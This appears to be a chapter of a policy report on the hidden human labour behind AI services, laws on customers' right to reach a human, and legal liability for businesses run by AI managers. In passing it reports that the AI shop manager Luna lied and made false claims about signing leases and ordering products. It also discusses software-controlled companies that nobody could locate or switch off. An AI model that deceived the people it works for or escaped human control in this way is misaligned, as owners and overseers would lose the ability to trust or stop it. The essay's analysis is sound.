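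Nearly all of AlgorithmWatch's interviewees train AI systems. Researchers know much less about the people who keep live services running, such as Presto's order takers or Waymo's agents. One likely reason is that researchers need an employer's permission to enter a call centre, whereas anyone can sign up to Outlier or post a flyer for freelancers. Studies of trainers are a poor substitute because, unlike someone grading answers at home, an order taker cannot take a break while a driver is waiting at the window.

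### Test purchases

In a test purchase, the tester buys something or reports a fault as a customer would, and records how long it takes and whether anyone fixes the problem. Buying two mugs from Andon Market took two weeks of emails, which shows how much this method can reveal about recourse. Most published examples, though, are single visits by reporters. Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market* asked Luna, the AI manager, about its job and whether an AI deserves pay. Such an interview is weak evidence of how the shop works, though it does show how Luna talks.

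Testers need to make many purchases to detect rare faults. If a shop overcharges one customer in 100, a tester who makes 20 purchases has an 82% chance of missing the problem. It takes about 300 purchases without an error to be 95% confident that the overcharging rate is below 1%.

Testers also can't see whether a person is doing the work. A driver who tested Presto Voice would have heard an automated voice repeat the order correctly, with no sign that a person had typed it. A long pause might have been a clue, but software can be slow too. Companies can treat testers better than ordinary customers. According to Quinn Emanuel, the government alleges that Saniger prioritised investors' orders so that Nate would seem to work smoothly. Testers should therefore use an ordinary account and not tell the company about the test.

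### Incident databases

Incident databases collect reports of harm from many places, which should help researchers to find patterns. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs one that uses AI to summarise news articles and classify each event as an "incident", in which harm has occurred, or a "hazard", in which it might occur. Each page carries a notice that the contents do not represent the OECD's official views.

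The entry on the dismissal at Andon Market shows why researchers should read the original articles. The title of the OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* continues with "Leading to Financial Losses", which suggests that the firing cost the shop money, but the explanation below it attributes the losses to Luna's limited memory and poor decisions. The shop's troubles had also begun months before the dismissal in August; Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) appeared in April.

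The entry mentions that people were involved in the final decision. It leaves out that Luna first suggested a warning, as MENA Startup Digest reported, and that Luna had forgotten its own attendance policy, as The Next Web said in its headline. Someone who read only the entry might conclude that AI managers are quick to fire people, but the fuller accounts describe one that let lateness continue until its owners intervened.

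An earlier OECD entry on the same shop reports that Luna lied, watched its staff and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. It lists three articles, but two have the same headline and are probably copies of one NBC News story. The AI that classified the articles nevertheless cited the distress of a painter who had dealt with Luna as its reason for calling one of these two an incident, and Luna's false claims about signing leases and ordering products as its reason for the other. Anyone who judges how well supported an entry is by its number of articles would count this story twice.

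Other entries have more basic errors. In OECD's *AI-Managed Café in Stockholm Raises Labor and Ethical Concerns*, the summary says no direct harm has occurred yet, but the explanation below it classes the café as an incident because its AI manager had violated labour rights. OECD's *Builder.ai Collapses After Falsely Claiming AI Capabilities* (September 2025) repeats the claim that the company relied on people instead of AI, almost three months after Orosz's correction. Two of the news articles it lists still had the 700 Indian programmers in their headlines.

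The database is useful for finding news coverage but unsuitable for counting harms, because it depends on what journalists choose to report. A shop with three employees and an AI manager attracts far more journalists than a call centre with hundreds of workers, and a customer who gives up on a $20 refund will almost never appear in the database.

### Logs from the operator

Logs preserve the exact words and their order, so they can settle questions that interviews can't. Andon Labs' published account of the dismissal shows that the lab had prompted Luna to look up its own rules. For *The First Human Fired by AI*, a Pirate Wires reporter also visited the shop, where an employee confirmed the firing. Checking part of a company's account with someone who was there makes the rest more credible.

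A log contains only what passed through the software. If a clerk notices a wrong price and quietly corrects it, the shop may appear from the log to have run without help. The company also chooses which parts of the log to publish. An outside auditor could reduce that problem by requesting all the records from a random sample of days.

Publishing logs can also harm the people in them. Andon Market had only three employees before the dismissal, so friends and regular customers could probably identify the dismissed worker even without a name. A company should get its workers' agreement before publishing records of an experiment, and workers should be able to refuse without losing their jobs.

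### A label for human labour

The most useful missing figure is the escalation rate. Companies that run live services seldom publish it, and when they do, they rarely include workers' pay or the time workers get for each case. Without these figures, outsiders cannot compare two services or tell whether one is becoming more automated.

After the Just Walk Out story spread in 2024, the blog onfocus suggested requiring companies to publish "human labor" numbers for their products, like the nutrition labels on food. Rahman and Sultana propose crediting individual workers through standard badges that freelancers can show to future clients, limits on how long non-disclosure agreements last, and documentation of the human work behind each AI system.

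The label is a good idea, but its usefulness would depend on what it counted. One difficulty is how to count work done before a sale. Suppose people spend 100,000 hours labelling videos to train a checkout system. That is six minutes of work per sale over a million sales, but less than four seconds over 100 million. A popular shop would seem to need far less human labour than a small one, although both had needed the same 100,000 hours. Reporting training separately from live work would be clearer.

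A large amount of human labour is also not bad in itself. Tokyo's DAWN café would have one of the highest numbers, and its customers go there partly to meet the people who operate its robots. If the aim is to help customers avoid exploitation, the label should also give the workers' hourly pay, counting unpaid training and waiting time as hours worked, and compare it with typical wages where they live.

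Such a label could probably be cheap to produce, since companies need many of these figures to decide how many people to hire. Checking the figures would be harder. Under its own definition, Presto could have labelled its service "85% automated" at restaurants where people entered every order, so a regulator would have to count help from any person, wherever they work.

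## Legal rights to reach a human

Spain and California have passed laws that entitle customers to reach a person. The European Union has done the same for financial services, and New York City has proposed a similar rule. Such a right could help a customer who cannot get a refund through a chatbot, whereas a label showing how much human labour a service uses would not.

Such a law can have five parts. Suppose again that a streaming service charges a customer twice for the same month. A disclosure rule requires the company to tell her that she is typing to software, so she doesn't assume that somebody has read her complaint. A route to a human gives her a button or command that ends the automated conversation. A time limit stops the company from then leaving her in a three-hour queue. A duty to settle the matter means that whoever answers must either be able to refund the second charge or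 pass her to someone who can. Enforcement gives the company a reason to comply with the other four parts.

The laws so far are most detailed about the route to a person and the time limit. They are much less detailed about the duty to settle the matter, and without that duty a customer can reach a person and still have no recourse.

### California's AB 1609

California's AB 1609 became law on 28 September 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final law is much milder than the early versions, according to the successive texts on CalMatters' Digital Democracy, a website that tracks California bills. It applies to businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally, and protects customers whose account address is in California.

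These businesses may not present a customer service chatbot as a human. If a reasonable person would probably mistake the chatbot for a human, the businesses must clearly disclose that it is artificial. During regular business hours, customers must be able to ask for a person on every platform where the business offers customer service, using ordinary commands, menu choices or spoken requests.

When a customer asks to speak to a person, the business must make a good-faith effort either to connect her within 15 minutes or to give her a specific time within one business day when somebody will call. After she gets through, it must try not to keep her on hold for more than 15 minutes at a time or an hour in total. Pharmacies can instead return a call within one business hour.

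The text does not limit appointments to busy periods. A company could offer them to every customer instead of answering within 15 minutes, so 15 minutes is not a maximum wait. An appointment may suit a customer better than holding, but it may also fall while she is at work.

The law exempts several types of provider, including hospitals, credit reporting agencies, and telephone and water services that comply with certain state rules. The time limit doesn't apply to requests sent by email, web form or voicemail. The definition of "services" also leaves out "services or parts of services" that offer a free option. A court may have to decide whether the law covers paying subscribers of a streaming company that has a free tier.

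Only public prosecutors can enforce AB 1609. The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one, but the law does not define what counts as one violation. If each customer who fails to reach a person counts separately, 1,000 such customers could cost a company almost $10 million. If a badly designed phone menu counts as one violation, the company would pay at most $5,000, or 0.001% of the revenue of the smallest business covered.

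Prosecutors may also struggle to prove a violation. A company meets the good-faith standard if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to achieve compliance, so evidence that some customers waited too long may not be enough. Emergencies and computer outages are also valid excuses, even though many customers most need a person during an outage.

Customers cannot sue under AB 1609 and receive none of the penalties. But they keep their rights under other laws, so someone in Jake Moffatt's position could still bring a claim over a chatbot's misleading advice.

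The legislature weakened AB 1609 considerably before passing it. The March 2026 version required companies to connect customers with a person within five minutes. An early draft also required companies to have a process for complaints about failing to reach an agent, which the legislature removed. The final law still covers far more industries than California's earlier food delivery law, which, according to Restaurant Dive, requires platforms to connect customers promptly with a person if automation cannot address the problem. AB 1609 also lets customers ask for a person without first showing that the bot has failed.

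### Spain's Law 10/2025

Spain's law is stricter and covers many more companies. BOE's *Ley 10/2025, de 26 de diciembre* (2025), the official text, applies to providers of basic services such as water, energy, transport and post, whatever their size. It also applies to other consumer businesses that meet any one of three conditions: at least 250 workers, more than €50 million in annual turnover, or more than €43 million on the balance sheet. Companies in the same group count together. Businesses have until 28 December 2026 to comply.

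The law bans customer service that consists only of answering machines or similar tools. A bot may answer first, but customers must be able to ask for a person from the main menu and at any later point in the conversation. That person must reply in real time. A customer who is dissatisfied with them can ask for a supervisor, who must take over during the same conversation. If no supervisor is free within three minutes, one must contact the customer on the same working day. The company may not cut customers off because they have waited too long.

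Companies must answer 95% of calls, "on average", in under three minutes, and must meet 95% of requests for a person within the same time. A bot can meet the first standard if it lets callers explain their problem and ask for a person, so a caller might wait almost three minutes for the bot and almost three more for a human.

The words "on average" make both standards ambiguous. They may mean that 95 of every 100 callers must each get an answer within three minutes, or that the average wait of those 95 must be no more than three minutes. Under the second reading, a company would comply even if 50 of them waited one minute and the other 45 waited five, because the average would be 2.9 minutes. Regulators will have to choose a reading, and the first seems closer to the law's purpose.

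Spain's law also requires companies to resolve most complaints within 15 working days and respond to complaints about wrong charges within five days. If they refuse a customer's request, they must address every point and give precise reasons, and a generic reply does not count. They must also tell the customer where else to take the dispute. The company bears the burden of proving that it complied.

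An accredited outside auditor must check the company's measurements each year, and the company must publish the audit on its website. Smaller providers of basic services can sometimes do this every two years. The audit allows an error of up to 5% in each measurement, so a company that connects 91% of requests in time could report 95% and pass. The audited figures are still far better evidence than the containment rates that companies calculate for themselves.

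Banks and telephone companies are exceptions because they mainly follow their own sectors' rules. A telephone company, for example, must eventually provide a person, but its customers have no right to a supervisor. Violating the law is normally a minor offence under the consumer code, unless there are aggravating circumstances.

### What EU law covers

In July 2026, some news reports suggested that everyone in the EU would soon be able to insist on speaking to a human. In *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot*, a report for the Irish radio station Newstalk, Wilson wrote that "shoppers" would have the right to speak to someone by phone and mentioned online retailers' chatbots.

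The rules behind these reports cover only financial services. According to Mason Hayes & Curran's *New rights for financial services consumers introduced* (2026), Ireland's finance minister signed regulations on 3 July that put EU Directive 2023/2673 into Irish law. The directive applies to financial contracts that consumers make at a distance, such as online loans or insurance policies. Ireland was late. EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2673* (2023) gives 19 December 2025 as the deadline for national laws and 19 June 2026 as the date the rules were meant to take effect.

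Even for financial services, the right is mainly about understanding a contract before signing it. The adopted directive, published by the Council of the EU, lets a consumer dealing with a company's online tools request and obtain human intervention before the contract is signed. Afterwards, the right applies only "in justified cases", which the directive's introduction says include renewals and major difficulties. The introduction adds that this later right should not unduly burden the company. It also says that human help should be free and available during business hours, but the directive sets no maximum waiting time.

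A customer who asks a chatbot about the excess on a travel insurance policy can therefore insist on speaking to a person before she buys it. If the insurer later rejects her claim, she would have to argue that hers is a justified case to reach one. The directive gives her no right to speak to a person if she buys a suitcase from an online shop.

Other EU rules fill part of the gap. The legal blog Inside Privacy notes in its *Digital Fairness Act Series* that the Consumer Credit Directive contains a similar right for borrowers. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, lets people contest some fully automated decisions before a human, but only if the effects are legal or similarly significant. That probably includes refusing someone a mortgage but not charging them for a second carton of milk.

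In a 2019 case that German consumer groups brought against Amazon, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that online sellers did not always have to provide a telephone number. A callback service or an online chat could be enough if customers could make contact quickly and communicate efficiently. Later that year, lawmakers changed the underlying directive to require a telephone number and an email address. But requiring sellers to list a number does not require a person to answer it, and the court did not decide whether an AI chatbot counts as efficient communication. Inside Privacy's view is that a chatbot cannot be the only means of contact, but that customers have no general right to a human across all industries.

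That could change under the Digital Fairness Act. The European Commission proposed it on 11 November 2026, with nearly twenty new obligations for companies that deal with consumers, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The European Parliament and national governments have yet to take positions on it.

### New York City and Congress

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed a rule on automated customer service on 20 October 2026. Businesses would have to disclose their use of it, offer customers a person and provide help in a "reasonable and timely manner". They would also have to avoid repeatedly sending people to menus that don't answer their questions. Sundaram (2026) reports in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* that the city calls the rule the first of its kind in the country.

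A business without any of the rule's approved routes to human help would face a "rebuttable presumption" of deceptive and unconscionable conduct, so the city could treat the missing route as a violation unless the business proved otherwise. Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* describes this presumption and the records businesses would have to keep. Those records would include the number of customers who had already used the system in the previous 72 hours, which would reveal many failures that a containment rate misses. They would also show whether a customer reached a person or only joined a queue, but not whether that person fixed the problem.

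The city was still receiving public comments in early November. If it adopts the rule, it seems likely to enforce it. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale warns clients to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department, which has gained funding and staff under its new commissioner, Samuel Levine.

Senators Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, and Jim Justice, a Republican, introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act in July 2025. The bill would require companies nationwide to disclose their use of AI and the location of their agents, and to transfer customers to a person in the United States on request. It would also make companies that move call centres abroad ineligible for certain federal grants and loans. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it before then.

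The table compares the two laws, the EU directive and New York's proposal.

| | California | Spain | EU directive | New York City (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Businesses with over $500 million in revenue | Basic services, and other medium-sized and large businesses | Sellers of financial services at a distance | Businesses with automated customer service |
| Disclosure | Yes, if people might mistake the bot for a human | Human agents must identify themselves; no matching rule for bots | Left to other EU law | Yes |
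| Route to a human | On request, during business hours | On request, at any point in the conversation | Before the contract; later in justified cases | Yes |
| Time limit | 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day | Three minutes for 95% of requests | None in minutes | "Reasonable and timely" |
| Duty to settle the matter | None | A supervisor on request, and a reasoned answer by a deadline | Only a duty to explain the contract adequately | No record of whether the person fixed the problem |
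| Enforcement | Public prosecutors | Consumer authorities, with outside audits | National authorities | The city, with the burden of proof on businesses that offer no route |

### Costs and queues

Business groups object mainly to the cost. CalChamber (2026), California's chamber of commerce, warned legislators in April 2026 that AB 1609 would impose "massive costs". At that point the bill required businesses to connect customers to a human within five minutes, so the warning is weaker evidence of what the law that passed would cost.

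Gartner has estimated that legal rights to reach a human could raise demand for human-assisted service by up to 30%. This is an upper limit, forecast while few such laws are in force, but it is useful for judging how large the burden might be.

In the earlier hypothetical example, a company's bot "contains" 600 of every 1,000 contacts, including 250 customers who give up, and human agents handle the other 400. A 30% increase in the agents' contacts would add 120, fewer than half the number of customers who gave up. At $5 each, these would cost the company $600, or 60 cents for each of the 1,000 contacts. The company may well add this to its prices. But if the extra callers are people the bot failed to help, the company is paying for help it previously avoided giving.

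The objection is stronger if the extra callers are people the bot could have served. Someone who insists on asking a person about opening hours makes everyone behind them wait longer. But all of these rules allow a company to have its bot answer first. A good bot would handle most of the easy questions, since few people will wait 15 minutes for an answer they already have.

Companies also worry about surges in demand. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026), testimony from a free-market think tank, accepted that reaching a human agent can be difficult but called the time limits in the five-minute version of the bill too rigid.

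Suppose an airline has 100 agents and each call takes six minutes, so they can answer 1,000 calls an hour. During a storm, 1,500 people call in one hour. At the end of that hour, 500 are still waiting, and the last will wait half an hour. The airline would need 120 agents to keep every wait within 15 minutes, and the extra 20 would have little to do in good weather.

California's final law largely answers this objection, because the airline can offer appointments to callers it can't reach in time. In Spain, one bad hour would hardly affect a measurement that companies report once a year. But Spanish companies must still meet a much shorter limit on ordinary days, so cost is a more serious concern there.

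Supporters reply that customers already lose time under the current system. Levine told reporters that companies had "hid behind technology to ignore customer complaints" and that the city wanted to save people time and money. The department cited research by Columbia Law School's Center for Law and the Economy and a campaign group, according to Protect Borrowers' *NYC Proposes Rule Banning AI Chatbot Abuses* (2026). Most customers in Gartner's survey considered it essential to have the option of a human, though the survey did not show how much they would pay for it.

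Chatbots Behaving Badly quotes a public comment on New York's proposal from someone who had spent more than four minutes yelling at a pharmacy's phone system and would have been satisfied with a voicemail inbox. Some of the worst problems could therefore be cheap to fix, and companies might reduce their queues by letting people leave a message that somebody has to answer.

Both sides have money at stake. The Communications Workers of America, which sponsored AB 1609, represents call-centre staff and benefits if companies need more of them (Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, *Zbur Bill Guaranteeing Access to Human Customer Service Passes Assembly*, 2026). This doesn't make the union's case for the bill wrong. However, AB 1609 would protect jobs without improving them, since it, like Spain's law, doesn't set agents' pay. The agents may also be contractors, so some of the new work could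 go to people on low wages abroad.

The right could also change how companies design their bots. A company that can keep customers from reaching a human saves money whether its bot solves their problems or frustrates them until they give up. If customers can easily switch to a human, frustrating them saves much less, and the company has to improve the bot to keep its costs low. This argument seems persuasive, but it depends on customers knowing about the right and using it.

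### A person who cannot decide

A company could meet every time limit for connecting customers to a person without solving their problems. AB 1609 defines a customer service agent as any natural person who provides direct service or support for the business, and it does not require that this person be able to issue a refund. The law would not have helped Moffatt, who easily reached a representative but still got no refund.

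In June 2026 CalChamber asked the legislature to clarify whether companies had to connect customers to "any live representative" or to a qualified one who could resolve the issue. The group also wanted callbacks and appointments to satisfy the requirement. The final law allows appointments and keeps the broad definition of an agent, so a company appears to comply even if it connects customers to a contractor who can only read from a script.

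There is a reasonable case for the broad definition, under which any live person counts. A company cannot have someone available within 15 minutes who can resolve every insurance dispute or technical fault, and letting every new employee approve large refunds would invite fraud. But lawmakers could have required companies to let agents correct obvious errors of up to, say, $100, and to transfer larger cases by a fixed date to someone with the authority to decide them.

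Spain comes closer to this. Customers there can ask for a supervisor, and the company must give a reasoned answer on time, though the law doesn't require the first person they reach to have any particular power. The customer whom the streaming service charged twice would get a response within five days in Spain, while in California she might speak to somebody within 15 minutes but hear only that the system shows no error.

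A supervisor may also lack the authority to help, and a company can give precise reasons for a bad decision. Still, a written refusal is useful to a customer who takes the dispute elsewhere. Moffatt won partly because of a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. A customer who gets only a sympathetic phone call may have nothing to show a tribunal.

### A small shop with an AI manager

Andon Market, the San Francisco shop run by the AI manager Luna, is far too small to be covered by AB 1609. Its sales in its first five months were equivalent to about $60,000 a year, and the bill's threshold is more than 8,000 times that. A company whose shops each sold $1 million a year would need more than 500 of them to be covered.

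The threshold makes sense for call centres, because a small shop can't staff a phone line all day. Lawmakers could also assume that customers of a small business would easily find its owner. An AI manager undermines that assumption, because getting past it to a person can now be as hard at a tiny shop as getting through a large company's phone menu. If Andon Labs' new agent, Pion, ran 1,000 small businesses for 1,000 different owners, the businesses could together serve a great many customers without any of them reaching the threshold.

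Lowering the threshold would not have helped John Torous and Jill Noorily, who spent two weeks trying to buy two mugs from Luna. AB 1609 protects California residents, and they work in Boston, so they probably don't count as customers under it. More importantly, they had already reached a human employee, who would meet the bill's definition of a customer service agent despite having no authority to take their money.

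The shop might have more duties in Spain. It would be too small for Law 10/2025 to apply, but the general consumer code, which does not have the same size threshold, requires businesses that provide customer service by telephone or electronically to offer "direct personal attention". Luna's telephone and email account would probably not meet this requirement on their own, although the code does not specify that the person providing the attention must be able to make a sale. The code also requires businesses to answer complaints within 15 days.

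## Who is legally answerable for a business without human managers

Customers who have no right to speak to a person may still be able to sue a person or, more often, a company. Software is not a legal person, so it cannot own money, owe wages or be a defendant. When an AI manager breaks a promise or causes an injury, courts look for the person or company using it. *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (Bayern, 2014) cites the Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of American law, which treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". A faulty ordering program therefore puts a café in roughly the same legal position as a faulty fridge would.

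This default works well at Andon Market, because Andon Labs signed the lease and is the formal employer. It works less well if the owner has disappeared, lives abroad or has no money, or if the loss is too small to sue over.

### Contracts, carelessness and defects

In law, an agent is someone who acts for another person, the principal. If a human buyer orders more than the principal allowed, the principal can sometimes refuse to pay, provided the supplier had no good reason to think the buyer had permission. An AI agent is not an agent in this legal sense, so its owner would struggle to refuse payment on those grounds. When the AI manager Mona ordered 6,000 napkins for the café in Stockholm, the order legally came from the company behind the café. A supplier who realised that the order was a mistake and rushed to ship it might have a weaker claim, but otherwise treating the order as the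 company's own protects people who deal with software in good faith.

The rule helps less when nobody can tell whose tool the software is. As JURIST points out, the other party to a contract on a site like RentAHuman could be the AI agent's developer, the account's owner or the site itself.

People who have no contract with the business, such as a pedestrian knocked over by a delivery robot, usually have to prove negligence, meaning that somebody failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. With an AI manager, the careless act might be giving it a job it couldn't do, or ignoring its earlier mistakes. Andon Labs knows that Luna lost the staff handbook, so if Luna now lost track of a fire inspection, the lab would struggle to argue that the failure was unforeseeable.

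It is harder to hold anyone responsible for the first mistake of a new kind. Krook (2026) argues in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that this creates a responsibility gap, because neither users nor developers can predict what an AI agent will do. The gap is a serious problem in criminal law, where prosecutors must often prove intent. It is less serious in negligence, where usually only the general kind of harm must be foreseeable. An owner who puts an AI agent in charge of a kitchen should expect it to mishandle some food, even without knowing which.

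Under product liability law, a manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defective product even if it took every precaution. The victim has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Courts have long been unsure whether software is a product or a service, but the EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product if it reaches the market after 9 December 2026. The directive also lets courts order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the company refuses. Courts can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, provided the victim shows that a defect is likely. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative instead.

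These are large improvements for people injured by software. The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, but not purely financial losses. It would not help a customer whom a shop wrongly charged for a second carton of milk, or a barista whose AI manager failed to pay him.

Even a customer who wins a case may not get the full amount. If a café's company had only $5,000, a customer with $50,000 in losses could recover at most a tenth of them, because the owners of a limited company do not normally pay its debts. The company can easily pay for a loss as small as Amy Pollick's $125, but the claim isn't worth filing.

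### A company emptied of people

The default rule assumes that somebody is behind the software. In his 1986 book *Rights, Persons, and Organizations*, the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a company where this gradually stops being true. It replaces its workers with machines, hands its decisions to computers, and finally buys back all its own shares, so that it has no owner. Customers would hardly notice, since the products and paperwork would look the same. Dan-Cohen argued that nothing in corporate law prevented such a company from existing.

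Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, turned the thought experiment into instructions. He used the limited liability company (LLC), an American form of business whose owners, called members, can arrange its affairs almost however they like. They do so in a private contract called an operating agreement. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, gives the method in four steps:

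1. A founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC does whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. The founder transfers the software, and any equipment it needs, to the LLC.
4. The founder leaves, and the LLC has no members.

The software is still not a legal person, but the LLC is, and it must follow the software's decisions. The software can therefore in effect buy property, hire staff and go to court, even if it isn't intelligent. In 2014 Bayern gave the example of a network of vending machines whose software pays people to refill them. He thought such a business might charge lower prices because it would not need to make a profit.

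The fourth step is the controversial one. Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law that several states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern argues that this limit is only a default, so the operating agreement can let the LLC continue without members for longer. The model law lists the rules that members cannot change, and the 90-day limit is not among them. Virginia's law sets no default time limit.

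Even dissolution would not end the company at once. It would still have to collect its debts, sell its assets and deal with lawsuits, which can take years. Bayern argues that software could control the company during that period too.

Matt Scherer, Bayern's main critic on this point, argues that a company stops being an LLC when its last member leaves. New York's law, for example, defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons". Bayern answers that this definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and that another part of the same law allows an LLC to continue for a time without members. Other states let people register "shelf" companies, which have no members until somebody wants to use them.

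Bayern seems to have the better argument about the wording. But Scherer's objection, as Bayern describes it, that courts would find the result absurd is more persuasive than Bayern allows. The rules Bayern cites mostly deal with temporary gaps in ownership, and a judge could accept those and still refuse to recognise a permanent one. When the last owner of a family company dies, the law gives the heirs 90 days to sort things out, which suggests that lawmakers expected a new owner. A shelf company also does no business while it waits for an owner.

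The founder could avoid the issue by setting up two LLCs that own each other and then leaving both. Each would have a member, as the law requires, but neither would have a human member. Another method keeps human members but prevents them from changing the software's instructions. Bayern imagines an LLC with 1,000 members, scattered around the country, whose operating agreement requires 990 of them to approve any change. The founder pays 20 of them to vote against every change, which leaves at most 980 votes in favour.

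These arrangements need only one state to allow them, because American courts generally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to questions about its internal management. Some states have moved in this direction. *Legal personhood corporate ownership and formation*, a forum post, lists Utah, Tennessee and Wyoming among those that had passed laws by June 2025 for companies governed by smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement automatically. Such companies can still have human participants, who may vote using cryptocurrency tokens.

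The absence of members matters less to an injured customer than it might seem, because a human member would not normally have to pay the company's debts anyway. Bayern himself thinks an LLC probably would not protect a designer who negligently released a dangerous system, since people remain liable for their own wrongs. But the customer does lose a person who can answer questions, agree to a settlement or order the software to stop.

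### LoPucki's warning and Davis's case

Lynn LoPucki, then a law professor at UCLA, takes the possibility much more seriously. *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) identifies four features of company law that make such businesses dangerous. Software can lawfully control most types of company in most countries. A company can quickly switch to the rules of another country or state. Governments often don't know who controls the companies they register. Governments also compete for registrations, so one that cracked down would lose business to the others.

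The third point is the strongest, and it applies equally to human criminals. Congress passed a law in 2021 that required most American companies to report their real owners, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. A victim may therefore be unable to tell whether a human or a program controls a company, let alone find the human.

LoPucki also discusses a suggestion that such a company might match assassins with clients and launder its fees through layers of other companies. Bayern responds to such fears by arguing that the law should punish the abuse, whatever the company's structure. Ordinary LLCs already help people hide their ownership of property, and nobody calls LLC law absurd because of it. This is a fair answer when a crime leaves a suspect, but it is less satisfying if the only decision-maker is a program that nobody can locate, since there would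 be no one to punish and perhaps no easy way to switch it off.

Jerry Davis, a professor of business and sociology at the University of Michigan, is more worried about wages and prices. In *Beware of the billion-dollar business with zero employees*, Davis (2026) argues that "algorithmic corporations" could pursue shareholder value without human hesitation. He thinks the parts of such a corporation already exist. The delivery company DoorDash has 23,700 employees and eight million drivers who are not employees, or about 340 drivers for each employee. In some American hospitals, nurses bid for shifts on an app, and each shift goes to the nurse who asks for the lowest hourly rate.

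Davis expects AI agents to go further by learning each worker's reservation wage, the lowest pay that person would accept. Suppose most hospitals would pay a nurse $40 an hour, but an agent learns that she is behind on her bills and would take $28. It offers $28 and she accepts. She is slightly better off than she would be without the shift, and the hospital saves $12 an hour because it has information she would rather have kept private. The hospital is exploiting her by Wertheimer's test of a competitive market without unequal information. The same agent could find the highest price each customer would pay. Davis describes a test in which 40 volunteers ordered the same groceries from the same stores at the same time through the Instacart app and got different prices.

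Nearly all of his examples come from companies that humans run, so they are better evidence against auctions for labour than against companies with no employees. The AI managers tried so far also seem rather different from the ones he predicted. Luna paid its clerks more than the minimum wage and excused 17 late arrivals. But Luna manages a research experiment, and a company that wanted to cut its wage bill could give its AI manager different instructions.

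Davis doesn't think this future is inevitable. He suggests that labour law could treat anyone who meets certain minimum standards as an employee, consumer law could limit personalised prices, and companies could be required to reveal their owners and directors so that non-humans cannot own them. The first two remedies would also apply to human-run companies, so they have the advantage of not requiring proof of who or what set the wage.

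### Who may dismiss a worker

Employment law has its own version of the default rule, under which an employer is answerable for what its software does to staff. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's software had unlawfully reduced couriers' access to shifts when they missed work, even if they were ill or on strike. The harder questions are who counts as the employer and whether a human must take certain decisions.

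The EU's Platform Work Directive presumes that people who find work through an app are the platform's employees if the platform controls their work, unless it proves otherwise. Platforms must explain how automated systems judge workers, and they may not process data about workers' emotional or psychological state. According to Simet and Bacciarelli's *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (2026), only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss a worker. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026) also mentions a right to contest significant decisions and have a human review them.

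Simet and Bacciarelli report on a survey of platform workers in Texas by the campaign group Human Rights Watch. Nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated their account at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. On these figures, up to about 15% of the workers temporarily lost their income despite doing nothing wrong. The true share could be lower, because people who have had trouble with an app may be more likely to answer such a survey.

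Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia were the only EU countries to put the directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026). Malta and Cyprus already had laws on the employment status of platform workers, while Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the directive. Unions warn that some of the remaining countries plan to weaken existing labour laws, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026).

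The delay matters because a worker generally can't enforce an EU directive against a private company until national law includes it. The EU's highest court can fine countries that are late, but the workers don't receive the money. In 2025 the court fined Germany €34 million for its delay over a directive on whistle-blowers.

Germany has published no draft for this directive either. Its food couriers show that having an employer may not be enough. Subcontractors often employ the riders, while the platform's app organises their work. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) supports a demand by the Bundesrat, which represents Germany's states, that platforms employ their riders directly. A business with an AI manager could create the same gap by hiring staff through an agency, which would be the formal employer but might know nothing about the software's orders.

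The EU Platform Work Directive probably doesn't cover a small shop or café, because it applies to digital platforms that organise people's work at a customer's request. Café customers buy coffee rather than booking a particular barista through an app. Countries could extend the rules to other workplaces in their national laws, but Germany has no plans to do so, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026).

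A barista in Stockholm gets more help from Article 22 of the GDPR. It lets people contest some fully automated decisions before a human, and it bans such decisions except in certain cases, such as when they are necessary for a contract. Small employers are not exempt.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority used these rules to fine Uber €824,990,000. Uber's software had deactivated drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, with no human involved, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French authority that worked on the case. The Next Web reports that only one GDPR fine has been larger and that Uber will appeal. The case began in 2020 with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 French drivers. A fine of this size should worry any large employer, but the drivers waited six years for it, and the money goes to the state.

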